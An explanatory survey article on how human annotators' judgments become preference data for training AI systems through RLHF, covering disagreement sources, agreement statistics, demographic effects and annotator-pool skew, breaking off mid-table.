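# Whose judgments train AI systems: sources of subjectivity in human preference data

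## How does a person's judgment become part of an AI system's training?

Human preference data is a record of what people thought of an AI system's answers. A person, called an annotator or rater, reads two answers to the same request and marks the better one, or reads a single answer and scores it. The recorded judgment is called a preference label. Chatbot developers collect many of these labels and train their models to produce the kind of answer annotators favored. This method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers first used it on simulated robots and Atari games, then on machine-written summaries, and by 2022 on general assistants that follow instructions.

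One of those assistants was OpenAI's InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described in unusual detail in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They wrote that the model had learned the preferences of "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)", and did not claim that it had learned human values at large. Other people, or the same people with other instructions, might have produced different labels and so a somewhat different model.

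### One label, from prompt to trained model

Someone asks a chatbot whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One answer lists factors to consider in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that it's a matter of personal taste. The pair comes from MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 such pairs. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses it as an example of annotators disagreeing. If one annotator picks the short answer, that choice is the label.

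Each label covers only one pair of answers. To extend the labels to answers nobody has judged, developers use them to train a second model, called a reward model. It takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a number that predicts how highly people would score that answer. For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, which produced 6 to 36 pairs per prompt for training the reward model. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, so the contractors had to guess what strangers wanted.

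The Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, connects the scores with the choices. If answer A has score *a* and answer B has score *b*, then

P(an annotator prefers A to B) = exp(*a*) / (exp(*a*) + exp(*b*))

If the short necklace answer has a score of 1.5 and the long one has a score of 0.5, the probability that an annotator picks the short answer is exp(1.5) / (exp(1.5) + exp(0.5)), which is about 4.48 / (4.48 + 1.65), or 0.73. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same result, because only the difference between the scores affects the probability.

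Training adjusts the scores until they fit the labels. Each vote for the short answer widens the gap between the two scores in proportion to the probability the reward model gave to the opposite vote, here 0.27. Each vote for the long answer narrows the gap in proportion to 0.73. These changes cancel out when 73 votes in 100 go to the short answer, so the gap encodes the vote share. The gap is the same whether 73 percent of people firmly prefer the short answer or everyone wavers and picks it 73 percent of the time, which matters a good deal when groups are divided.

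In the last stage, the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the language model toward answers with higher scores. A penalty for moving too far from the starting model keeps the answers close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. Ouyang and colleagues ran this stage on about 31,000 prompts using only the reward model's scores, with no human labels. The method in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) also learns from annotators' choices but skips the separate reward model. It replaces the scores in the Bradley–Terry formula with the language model's own probabilities for the two answers, each relative to the starting model's.

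### Where people still decide in 2026

Much training now happens without anyone comparing answers. When a program can check the result, as with a sum or a piece of code that has to pass a test, developers can reward correctness directly. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from his post-training course, treats preferences as the tool for questions with no right answer, such as which of two poems is better. A program can also label preference pairs. For example, a developer asks a model to describe the ocean, once with an instruction to use only lowercase letters and once without, and a few lines of code mark the lowercase answer as preferred. Lambert reports that in narrow domains like this, automatic pairs can work better than pairs that someone judged for quality.

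Developers also have another language model make the comparisons, following written principles or a scoring rubric. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues described training data for which a text rubric was the only human supervision. But a person wrote the rubric, and a word like "harmful" is open to interpretation whether a person or a model applies it. When a program checks answers instead, a person still chooses the tasks and decides what the program accepts.

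People's judgments are also used to check the AI judge. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), which tests how well AI assistants support their users' agency, used OpenAI's o3 model for scoring and compared its scores with those of 468 paid online workers, who assessed 900 answers, with about five assessments per answer. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, o3 reached 0.58 with the workers' average score, while individual workers reached only 0.32 with the average of the others. This is good evidence that o3 came closer to the typical opinion than a typical worker did. It is weaker evidence of good judgment, because a worker with an unusual but well-considered view lowers the human figure. The researchers also reviewed the disputed cases themselves and mostly sided with o3, though this review relied on their own judgment.

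Developers still pay for human comparisons. Lambert says a typical contract for human data costs around $500,000 and that much of the first batches is thrown away. Lambert also notes that Arena, a company built on public votes comparing models side by side, reached annualized revenue of about $100 million in 2026. Outsiders can't easily tell how much weight a particular developer gives to human labels. Lambert calls the collection of preference data the most opaque part of post-training, and laboratories normally keep their instructions to annotators private.

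### Why two labels differ

In the necklace example, two annotators might choose different answers because one likes a full list of considerations and the other wants a quick reply. A single annotator might also pick the long answer on Monday and the short one on Thursday. The instructions might call for the "more helpful" answer without specifying whether length counts. Or an annotator might misread the question or click the wrong option.

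Collecting more labels averages out wavering and stray clicks, but if people want different things, it only measures the split more exactly. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of work on annotator disagreement, makes this distinction between random variation and systematic variation, which a model can learn. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, argue that better annotator training and clearer guidelines can reduce errors, whereas legitimate differences between people should stay in the data. They concede that telling the two apart is difficult in practice. It is often impossible because, as they point out, major public preference datasets come from a single annotator or keep only a combined label.

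Unclear instructions are the easiest cause of disagreement to demonstrate, because agreement rises after a rewrite. *BeaverTails* (2023), a project on harmful and harmless answers, employed 70 full-time crowdworkers. Researchers and crowdworkers differed over what made an answer harmless, including whether it also had to be correct and how an assistant should handle gun control or the legalization of marijuana. The researchers attributed the disagreement to criteria that were too simple and revised them. Over two months, agreement rose from 60–70 percent to 88–92 percent.

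Zhang and colleagues still provide the fullest inventory of the other causes. They obtained the individual labels behind two datasets. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each pair of answers. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each answer from 1 to 5, though the original public release dropped the examples with high disagreement. Leaving out cases where everyone's preference was slight, annotators disagreed about which answer was better in 39 percent of MultiPref pairs and 24 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs. The researchers then read samples of the disputed pairs and sorted the causes into ten types. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100 percent.

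| Class | Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Prompt open to several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
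| Refusals | One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Invented facts, broken output and other faults | 14% | 24% |

Length ranks first in both datasets. The "errors" in the last row are faults in the answers that one annotator missed or took less seriously than another did, so the row only partly counts annotators' mistakes. Zhang and colleagues conclude that individual tastes explain most disagreement, and that factors such as length, complexity and vague prompts contribute to over 75 percent of it. That may be somewhat too confident, because almost any two answers differ in length or format, and a reader who looks for the cause afterwards will find a difference of style even where an annotator merely wavered. The researchers also agreed only moderately with one another about the causes.

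Researchers can measure how much people waver by having them label the same material twice. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, did this with 33 graduate students and 720 items from a public Anthropic dataset. The students scored single answers from 1 to 5 and, at another time, chose between the two answers in each pair. Two students labeled each item. They agreed on 59 percent of items when they chose directly, and on 54 percent when the researchers inferred their preferences from the scores. A student's own verdicts in the two formats matched on 60 percent of items, only slightly more often than two different students agreed.

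Students also disagreed severely on roughly a tenth of the items in each format, but the overlap between the two sets of disputed items was only 0.25, where 1 would mean identical sets. Dsouza and Kovatchev take this to mean that difficulty lies more in the form of the task than in the items. The result fits that reading but doesn't isolate the cause. No student repeated the same format, so the effect of changing the format can't be separated from students changing their minds. With two labels per item, chance alone would also move some items in and out of the disputed set.

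### How much do annotators agree?

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which two annotators give the same label. Its weakness is that people who choose at random also agree fairly often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Take two annotators who each judge the same 100 pairs (the numbers are invented):

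| | Second annotator picks A | Second annotator picks B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator picks A | 45 | 10 | 55 |
| First annotator picks B | 15 | 30 | 45 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The two annotators agree on 45 + 30 = 75 of the 100 pairs, so raw agreement is 0.75. If each had picked at random but kept the same totals, both would choose A with probability 0.55 × 0.60 = 0.33 and both would choose B with probability 0.45 × 0.40 = 0.18. Chance agreement is therefore 0.51, and kappa is (0.75 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51), or about 0.49. If the task were instead to flag harmful answers, and each annotator called about 85 in 100 harmless, chance agreement would rise to nearly 0.75 and the same raw agreement would give a kappa of about zero.

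Ouyang and colleagues reported 72.6 percent raw agreement among the contractors who labeled InstructGPT's training data. A separate group, which OpenAI hired without a screening test and whose labels it did not use for training, agreed 77.3 percent of the time, so screening did not lead to higher agreement. The reward models predicted the choices of the contractors they had learned from with 72.4 percent accuracy, about the rate at which those contractors agreed with one another.

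In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic's researchers reported lower agreement, about 63 percent, and called it poor. But their figure compares researchers with crowdworkers, while OpenAI's from the same year compares contractors with each other, and the prompts were different. Neither paper corrects for chance. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, a guide for medical researchers, lists a fair coin toss among the accepted definitions of chance. By that definition, and ignoring ties, 72.6 percent corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45 and 63 percent to about 0.26. Zhang and colleagues report similar values for the later datasets, 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2, using a version of kappa that gives larger disagreements more weight.

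High agreement doesn't prove that labels are good, either. Dsouza and Kovatchev also derived labels from small language models with up to 8 billion parameters. Most pairs of models they compared agreed with each other at a kappa above 0.8, well above the level of agreement among the students, but the models agreed only moderately with the students.

### One standard or many views

Whether low agreement is a fault depends on what the annotators were asked to do. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes prescriptive annotation, in which guidelines set one standard for everyone to apply, from descriptive annotation, which invites personal views. Disagreement under prescriptive instructions means that someone misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines have a gap, while under descriptive instructions it may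 be what the researcher hoped to record.

In one experiment, 60 annotators in three groups of 20 labeled 200 Twitter posts. The first group said whether they personally felt each post was hateful, and reached 73.9 percent raw agreement with a kappa of 0.20. The second group, which had detailed guidelines on what counts as hate speech, reached 93.7 percent and 0.78. The third group answered the same question as the second but had only a short definition, and reached 72.5 percent and 0.15. The definition alone did not improve agreement, and annotators without detailed guidance seem to have fallen back on their own views. The guidelines made labels more consistent, but agreement figures can't show whether the guidelines described hate speech correctly.

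In *The Empty Signifier Problem*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) applied the distinction between prescriptive and descriptive approaches to preference data. They class OpenAI's WebGPT, an earlier system that answered questions with the help of web searches, as prescriptive because its contractors received a video and detailed instructions meant to reduce noise in the labels. They class Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data as descriptive because the company mostly let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. The design therefore allowed for some of the disagreement between those crowdworkers and Anthropic's researchers.

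OpenAI gave InstructGPT's contractors written instructions and told them to use their best judgment as well. The instructions changed during the project, from putting helpfulness to the user first in the training data to putting truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. A contractor who followed both sets of instructions could therefore prefer one answer to a dangerous request in training and a different answer in the evaluation.

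## How much do labels depend on the annotator's background?

Annotators given identical instructions still differ in background. Researchers usually study how this affects labels by asking annotators for their gender, age, race, country or education and comparing the labels of the resulting groups. Most of this work concerns toxicity and safety labels, where an annotator judges one text at a time, so the findings may not carry over fully to choices between two answers. For instance, a strict annotator gives harsh scores to everything, but strictness makes no difference when the annotator only chooses the better answer.

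### How large are the differences?

Some of the clearest differences concern text about race. For *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked 641 people in the United States to rate how offensive 15 online posts were on a scale from 1 to 5. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five were in African American English (a group of dialects common among Black Americans), and five contained swearwords that did not refer to anyone's identity. Participants also answered questions about their beliefs. The table gives the correlation between each belief and a participant's average rating for each kind of post. Correlations run from −1 to 1, and "none" means the researchers found no significant link.

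| Participant's outlook | Prejudiced posts | Dialect posts | Posts with swearwords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | none | none |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.45 | none | none |
| Conservative politics | −0.37 | none | 0.17 |
| Traditionalism | −0.21 | none | 0.25 |
| Insistence on "correct" English | −0.15 | none | 0.11 |

Conservative participants found the prejudiced posts less offensive than liberals did, but found the swearing more offensive. In a second study, where 173 people rated 571 posts, conservatives also rated posts in African American English as more offensive. An annotator pool with more conservatives would therefore produce milder labels for some texts and harsher labels for others.

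Participants' race mattered less than their beliefs. Black participants rated the prejudiced posts 3.85 on average and White participants 3.59, a gap of 0.30 standard deviations, and the two groups did not differ reliably on the dialect posts. The high correlation between ratings and racist beliefs is less surprising than it looks, because people are unlikely to find a statement offensive if they agree with it. The questionnaire measured, among other things, whether people deny racial inequality, and one of the posts dismissed anti-Black racism as no big deal.

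The evidence from chatbot conversations is more mixed. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) contains safety ratings for conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. In one part, 104 US raters judged all 350 conversations, after the researchers excluded 19 other raters for poor-quality work. Most annotation projects use three to five raters per item, far too few to compare groups. The DICES raters answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar concerns, and a single "yes" marked the conversation as unsafe. A second part has 990 conversations, each with 60 to 70 ratings from people in India and the United States.

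In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023), Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues analyzed both parts together, with a total of 252 raters. In one conversation, a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully answers that it will be there when the user returns. Of the 25 White raters, 36 percent called this unsafe, compared with 70 percent of the 23 Black raters. The researchers picked this conversation as an illustration, and it isn't typical. Across all 1,340 conversations, neither race nor gender had a clear effect on its own.

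Combinations of race and gender did have an effect on labels. Homan and colleagues estimate that East Asian women were about half as likely as White men to call a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely than White raters to avoid the "safe" label. But the data include only 24 East Asian raters of either gender, so the first estimate depends on very few people. The paper also reports a strong effect of age, but its text and a figure caption contradict each other on the direction. The largest differences were between phases of data collection, which used different raters and partly different conversations.

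### When group averages match

Some comparisons find very little difference between groups of annotators. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write everyday dilemmas, such as whether a manager who fears layoffs should admit it to the team or hide it. Each of 2,262 dilemmas was judged by ten of the 550 raters, who chose the preferable of two actions. One action always expressed a tendency such as empathy or assertiveness, and the other went against it. The table shows the percentage of the time that different groups of raters supported the tendency.

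| Tendency | England | US | Age 18–34 | Age 55+ | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assertiveness | 49 | 49 | 51 | 48 | 49 | 49 |
| Emotion regulation | 50 | 46 | 48 | 51 | 47 | 48 |
| Empathy | 42 | 42 | 47 | 42 | 41 | 43 |
| Impulsiveness | 43 | 41 | 43 | 41 | 42 | 42 |

The paired groups differ by at most five points, and most pairs differ by two or less. This is good evidence that the groups have similar overall leanings when they give advice about daily life, but weaker evidence that they agree about particular dilemmas. For example, if 80 percent of women and 20 percent of men favored the empathetic action in one dilemma, and the figures were reversed in another, both groups would average 50 percent despite disagreeing sharply on each dilemma.

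The design also made similar averages more likely. The researchers steered some dilemmas toward the tendency and others away from it, which pulls every group's average toward the middle. They did not report results by race, religion or politics, and raters from outside England and the United States supplied only about 7 percent of the ratings. Even so, the result helps balance the studies of offensive language, because people ask chatbots for this kind of everyday advice.

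Comparing average ratings can't establish that two groups judge alike, even on a single text, because different sets of ratings can have the same average. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) gives the example of an online comment that condemns laws about what women may do with their bodies. On a five-point scale of offensiveness, four men rated it 2, 2, 3 and 3, and four women rated it 1, 1, 3 and 5. Both groups average 2.5, but the men's ratings are near the middle while the women's span the whole scale. With only four people in each group, this difference could easily be chance.

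### From a group average to one person

The average difference between Black and White participants in Sap and colleagues' study was small compared with the differences among individuals within each group. Their average ratings for the prejudiced posts were 3.85 and 3.59, a gap of 0.26 points. Dividing that gap by the reported effect size of 0.301 gives the typical spread of participants around their own group's average, which is about 0.86 points, more than three times the gap.

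Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, splits neatly into two parts:

total variance = variance within groups + variance between group averages

If the two groups were the same size, each group's average would lie 0.13 points from the overall average. The variance between groups would be 0.13² ≈ 0.017 and the variance within groups 0.86² ≈ 0.74. Race would then account for 0.017 / (0.017 + 0.74), or about 2 percent of the total variance.

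Knowing a participant's race reduces the typical error in guessing their average rating from 0.87 points to 0.86. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Black participant has a higher average rating than a randomly chosen White participant about 58 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no difference. Single ratings would be harder to predict, since these figures use each participant's average over five posts.

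Annotators' beliefs predict their labels better. Scores on racist beliefs had a correlation of −0.51 with the labels, which accounts for about 26 percent of the variance (the square of the correlation). Knowing a participant's score would cut the typical error in predicting their labels by about 14 percent. This is a large effect by the standards of this research, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained.

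Treating a group's average as a description of its members is called the ecological fallacy. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) took models that learn how each annotator labels toxicity and added components for the annotators' demographic groups. The additions did not significantly improve the models' predictions of the labels.

Homan and colleagues found a similar result in their analysis of the chatbot conversations. A statistical model based only on which rater and which conversation each label came from accounted for 58.8 percent of the variation. Adding demographics and the phase of data collection raised this to 60.4 percent. Both studies indicate that demographics add little once a developer has a person's own labels. Neither proves that background is unimportant, because a model that tracks each rater already includes the effects of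 that rater's background. If Black raters are stricter on average, for example, the model's estimates for individual Black raters already reflect that.

*Beyond Demographics* (2025) compares the two kinds of information more directly, by fine-tuning language models to predict how individuals would rate a text. Adding an annotator's gender, age, race and education did not significantly improve the predictions, while training on individuals' own annotations improved them by a relatively large margin. According to Occhipinti and colleagues, the data combined five earlier collections, covering intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment, so the null result doesn't come from one unusual task. The *Beyond Demographics* researchers acknowledge that the four attributes may leave out important ones. Political views are an obvious candidate, given what Sap and colleagues found.

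Some of the variation within groups probably comes from annotators being inconsistent, as the graduate students were in Dsouza and Kovatchev's experiment. But a person's past labels help predict their later ones, so part of the variation comes from lasting differences between people of the same age, race and gender. Some of these differences may be habits, such as strictness or a preference for the middle of the scale, and it isn't clear how much of them would remain if annotators chose between two answers instead.

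### What do the categories stand for?

Aroyo and colleagues describe demographics as proxies for social experiences that are difficult to measure, and hardly anyone thinks that a birth year or census category directly causes a label. These proxies work well only when they track the experience that matters for the text being labeled, and how closely they do so varies a great deal.

Demographics can be a proxy for beliefs. *D3CODE* (2024), a study of offensiveness with 4,309 participants in 21 countries, traces disagreement to people's moral values and the norms of their societies. Sap and colleagues' results fit this account, since annotators' racist beliefs and politics predicted their ratings of prejudiced posts much better than their race did. Researchers who can ask annotators about their beliefs have less need to infer them from demographics.

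Experience of harm may also explain some differences between groups. Homan and colleagues suggest that Black raters reacted more strongly to the lynching conversation because of generations of racist violence. This is plausible, but the data don't show what any rater or their family had been through. The researchers also cite an earlier study by Kumar and colleagues in which 17,280 people rated social media posts. LGBTQ+ raters were more likely to call a post toxic, but people who often witnessed others being targeted were less likely to. So contact with abuse doesn't always make people more sensitive to it. Some may get used to it, or people who are hard to shock may spend more time in places where it is common.

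Knowledge of a language also matters, and demographics can be a poor guide to it. Sap and colleagues expected White annotators to find African American English more offensive than Black annotators did, but their data did not support this. They note that views of the dialect vary among Black people and that people who aren't Black increasingly use it on social media. A developer looking for raters who understand the dialect would be safer asking about the dialect than about race. In international studies, raters who work in a second language may miss an insult or see one where none was meant, and the results could look like a cultural difference in values.

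Groups may also read the task differently. For one safety question in DICES, raters judged whether the chatbot had engaged in or downplayed a controversial topic. A rater who counts any mention of politics will answer "yes" more often than one who counts only taking sides, even if both have the same idea of safety. Röttger and colleagues' hate speech experiment suggests that detailed guidelines would remove some of these differences, along with genuine differences of opinion.

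Which background traits matter depends on the topic. *GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier study of sentiment labels in which racial groups differed systematically but men and women did not. In the safety ratings, neither race nor gender mattered much until the researchers combined them. A trait that affects how people label slurs may have nothing to do with whether they prefer short answers, so a finding that "background matters" is hard to use unless it specifies the topic.

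*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) lets researchers study several of these factors together. The project recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers from many places, including samples that match the census populations of the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants first completed a survey about their background, their familiarity with language models and what they wanted from these models. A pseudonymous ID links each participant's survey answers to their ratings, so researchers can study individuals as well as groups. The project targeted value-laden prompts and cross-cultural controversies, where differences between annotators should be easiest to find, so the differences in this dataset are probably larger than they would be for routine requests.

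In a dataset like this, people in different countries may rank models differently because they discuss different topics. If people in one country mostly discuss politics and people in another mostly discuss relationships, models that handle politics better may rank higher in the first country, even if people in both would agree about any given answer. To find out whether tastes differ, researchers have to compare ratings on the same topic, and preferably of the same answers.

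### Do members of a group agree with one another?

Members of a group can often disagree with each other even when the group's average is far from another group's. The gap between Black and White raters was wide for the lynching conversation. If "unsure" counts as not unsafe, two randomly chosen Black raters give the same verdict with probability 0.70² + 0.30² = 0.58. For two White raters the figure is 0.36² + 0.64², or about 0.54, and for one Black and one White rater it is 0.70 × 0.36 + 0.30 × 0.64, or about 0.44. Raters of the same race do agree more often, but two Black raters would still disagree 42 percent of the time.

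Prabhakaran and colleagues ran this kind of test on whole datasets. They measured agreement among the members of a group and agreement between members and outsiders, using versions of Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that works with any number of raters. They then divided the first measure by the second, so a ratio above 1 means that members agree more with each other than with outsiders. To check whether a result could be due to chance, they repeatedly shuffled the demographic profiles among the raters and recalculated it.

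They applied the method to the 350 DICES conversations and to a set of offensiveness ratings from 4,309 raters in 21 countries and eight regions, the same figures as D3CODE. The table shows some of the groups.

| Task | Group | Agreement among members | Agreement with outsiders | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot safety | White men | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| Chatbot safety | Latine women | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
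| Chatbot safety | White women | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Chatbot safety | Asian women | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |
| Offensiveness | Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.142 | 0.104 | 1.36 |
| Offensiveness | North America | 0.143 | 0.110 | 1.31 |
| Offensiveness | Western Europe | 0.135 | 0.111 | 1.22 |
| Offensiveness | Indian cultural sphere | 0.103 | 0.099 | 1.04 |
| Offensiveness | Sinosphere | 0.087 | 0.087 | 1.00 |

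In most regions, people agreed more with each other than with people from other regions, so culture does affect these labels. The ratio of agreement within the region to agreement with outsiders remained statistically significant for Sub-Saharan Africa, North America and Western Europe after a correction for the large number of tests. But agreement within every region was low, and in the Sinosphere (countries with historical ties to Chinese culture) people agreed no more with each other than with the rest of the world. A high ratio can also be misleading. Raters over 50 in the Sinosphere had a ratio of 2.2, but their agreement with each other was just 0.14, and the ratio was high mainly because their agreement with outsiders was only 0.06.

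Asian women are the hardest group to describe as having a shared preference. According to Homan and colleagues, East Asian women differed on average from White men, calling conversations unsafe less often. Yet the Asian women in the DICES data agreed with outsiders more than with each other. The data included only nine Asian women and nine White men, so neither row of the table is a firm finding about the wider population. Among the ratios for chatbot safety, only the one for White men remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

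Like kappa, alpha drops when one label dominates, and "safe" labels outnumbered "unsafe" ones by about two to one. The researchers found much higher agreement with other measures, such as the share of raters who chose the most popular label. Full agreement is still rare. Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) report in *The Ghost Annotator* that raters were unanimous on 1.9 percent of the posts in Sap and colleagues' data, with five or six raters per post. Unanimity is hard to reach on a five-point scale, where a 4 and a 5 count as disagreement.

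Group differences matter even when raters within each group disagree, because training uses the combined labels. Most White raters chose something other than "unsafe" for the lynching conversation, while most Black raters called it unsafe. A developer could therefore reverse the label by changing who is in the annotator pool, even with little idea how any particular annotator would vote.

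## How narrow are annotator pools, and does the narrowness reach the model?

The two annotator pools that outsiders know most about are those OpenAI and Anthropic described fairly fully in 2022. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) includes both accounts in a survey of how companies document their training.

| | OpenAI's InstructGPT | Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data |
|---|---|---|
| Hired through | Upwork and Scale AI | Amazon's Mechanical Turk, later Upwork |
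| Chosen for | Handling of sensitive content, agreement with researchers | High output |
| Background | 53% Southeast Asian, 17% American | All based in the US, 68% White |
| Gender | About half women, half men | About half women, half men |
| Age | 75% under 35 | About 80% aged 45 or younger |
| Education | 90% with a degree | Over 70% with a degree |

Both pools were younger and better educated than almost any population whose judgments a developer would want the labels to represent. OpenAI also narrowed its pool by opinion, testing candidates and favoring those who agreed with its researchers about which content was sensitive and which answers were better. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, observes that testing annotators against the designers' own labels treats annotators as extensions of the designers, hired to judge cases the designers have no time for. Anthropic picked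 the most prolific workers and did not filter for agreement. This probably tilted its pool toward people with many hours for online piecework.

The pools were also small. Chalkidis puts early ones at 30 to 40 people. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports that 115 annotators made the 169,352 comparisons in Anthropic's public dataset, an average of nearly 1,500 each. At that rate, one person's preference for long answers can affect a noticeable part of the data. The PRISM project, by contrast, collected 27,172 comparisons from 1,500 people.

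Some preference data comes from visitors to public websites. Anthropic first trained its reward models partly on votes from Stack Exchange and Reddit, then on its crowdworkers' choices. On the public voting site Arena, any visitor can vote, and nobody recruits voters to match a population. They judge answers to their own questions.

### What developers disclose now

Chalkidis graded the public documents of six model families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma and Qwen) on ten questions, including who chose the training objectives and how the company hired its annotators. Only early versions of GPT, Claude and Llama came with high-quality information. OpenAI published nothing more about hiring annotators after InstructGPT. Google wrote that it considers gender presentation, age, race and ethnicity for "certain data creation and evaluation initiatives", but did not specify whether these include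 preference data. Alibaba's reports on Qwen don't describe how it hired annotators. Some of the latest documents leave it unclear whether the company trained on human labels at all.

The survey covers releases up to GPT-5 in August 2025. It relies on public documents, so a company could recruit annotators carefully and still get a low grade. Chalkidis suspects that companies withhold details as trade secrets, but thinks they may also have shifted their attention to reasoning and agents, or may have little new to report about human feedback.

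This evidence mostly leaves out today's specialist contractors. For Claude 3 and Claude 4, Anthropic mentioned "data work platforms" that hire and manage workers, and listed tasks such as selecting preferred outputs and probing for vulnerabilities, but did not give the workers' professions, countries or numbers. Pay is a small clue to what the market values. Zhang and colleagues, most of whom worked at Meta, hired annotators through a data labeling platform for between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on country and education. But their dataset was for public research, and commercial projects may hire quite different people.

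### How an unbalanced pool shifts a label

A simple formula gives the error that an unbalanced pool introduces into an average score:

skew = sum over groups of (pool share − population share) × group's mean score

Suppose annotators score how harmful an answer is from 0 to 100. One group makes up 30 percent of the population and gives the answer 70 on average. Everyone else gives it 50. The population's mean is 0.30 × 70 + 0.70 × 50 = 56. If the group supplies only 10 percent of the pool, the calculation is

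(0.10 − 0.30) × 70 + (0.90 − 0.70) × 50 = −14 + 10 = −4

The pool's mean is therefore 52. If the developer labels every answer with a mean above 55 as harmful, this answer would be labeled harmless with the actual pool but harmful with a representative one.

With two groups, the skew is the gap in shares (20 points) times the gap in scores (20 points), so an unbalanced pool doesn't shift the average where the groups agree. Even where they disagree, only answers near the cutoff change labels. An answer with a population mean of 80 would fall to 76 and keep its label. Real gaps between groups can be much smaller. With the 0.26-point racial gap that Sap and colleagues found on their five-point scale, the same gap in shares would move the average by 0.05 points. But where the skew is large, more labels from the same pool don't help, because in the example they would only bring the average closer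 to 52.

The same arithmetic applies to choices between two answers, with vote shares in place of scores. If 70 percent of the smaller group and 45 percent of everyone else prefer answer A, then A wins 52.5 percent of votes in the population but 47.5 percent in the pool. A reward model that follows the Bradley–Terry formula would learn from the pool to score B 0.1 above A, when the population's votes would put A 0.1 above B.

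Xu and colleagues compare building a preference dataset to running a survey. They recommend that developers define the target population, recruit to quotas and correct any remaining imbalance by weighting, as survey researchers do. In the harm example, each label from the smaller group would count 0.30 / 0.10 = 3 times and every other label 0.70 / 0.90 ≈ 0.78 times, which restores the mean of 56. Weighting makes the estimate less precise, because 10 of every 100 labels now carry 30 percent of the weight. If the labels vary equally within both groups, 100 weighted labels are about as informative as 69 labels from a balanced pool. Weighting also works only if the developer recorded each annotator's group and hired at least some people from every group.

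Even a pool with perfect shares can be skewed if the members who become annotators differ from those who don't. A fuller formula therefore adds a second term:

additional skew = sum over groups of pool share × (mean of the group's annotators − mean of the whole group)

Screening affects this second term. Suppose the developer in the example hires enough people from the smaller group to reach 30 percent of the pool, but keeps only those who tend to agree with its researchers. These annotators score the answer 60 on average instead of 70. The pool's mean is then 0.30 × 60 + 0.70 × 50 = 53, which is still below the cutoff even though the pool's demographics look right.

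### Do models tuned on different groups behave differently?

A skewed label matters in practice only if it changes what the model does. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this fairly directly by tuning models on the ratings of one group at a time. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, each of whom rated five answers to gender-related prompts for toxicity, emotional awareness, helpfulness and two other qualities. The researchers generated the answers with a small model without safety filters so that some would be objectionable.

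Men rated the answers as 18 percent less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them as 27 percent more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them as 44 percent more emotionally aware than White participants did. These figures come from a regression on ordered categories, so they most likely describe differences in the odds of a higher rating rather than distances along the rating scale.

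For the main test, the researchers took the same number of ratings from each group in a comparison and separately tuned seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on each group's ratings.

| Groups compared | Quality measured | Group whose ratings led to the larger improvement | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals and conservatives | Emotional awareness | Liberals | 5.0 points |
| White and Black participants | Emotional awareness | White participants | 4.7 points |
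| Women and men | Toxicity | Women | 3.4 points |

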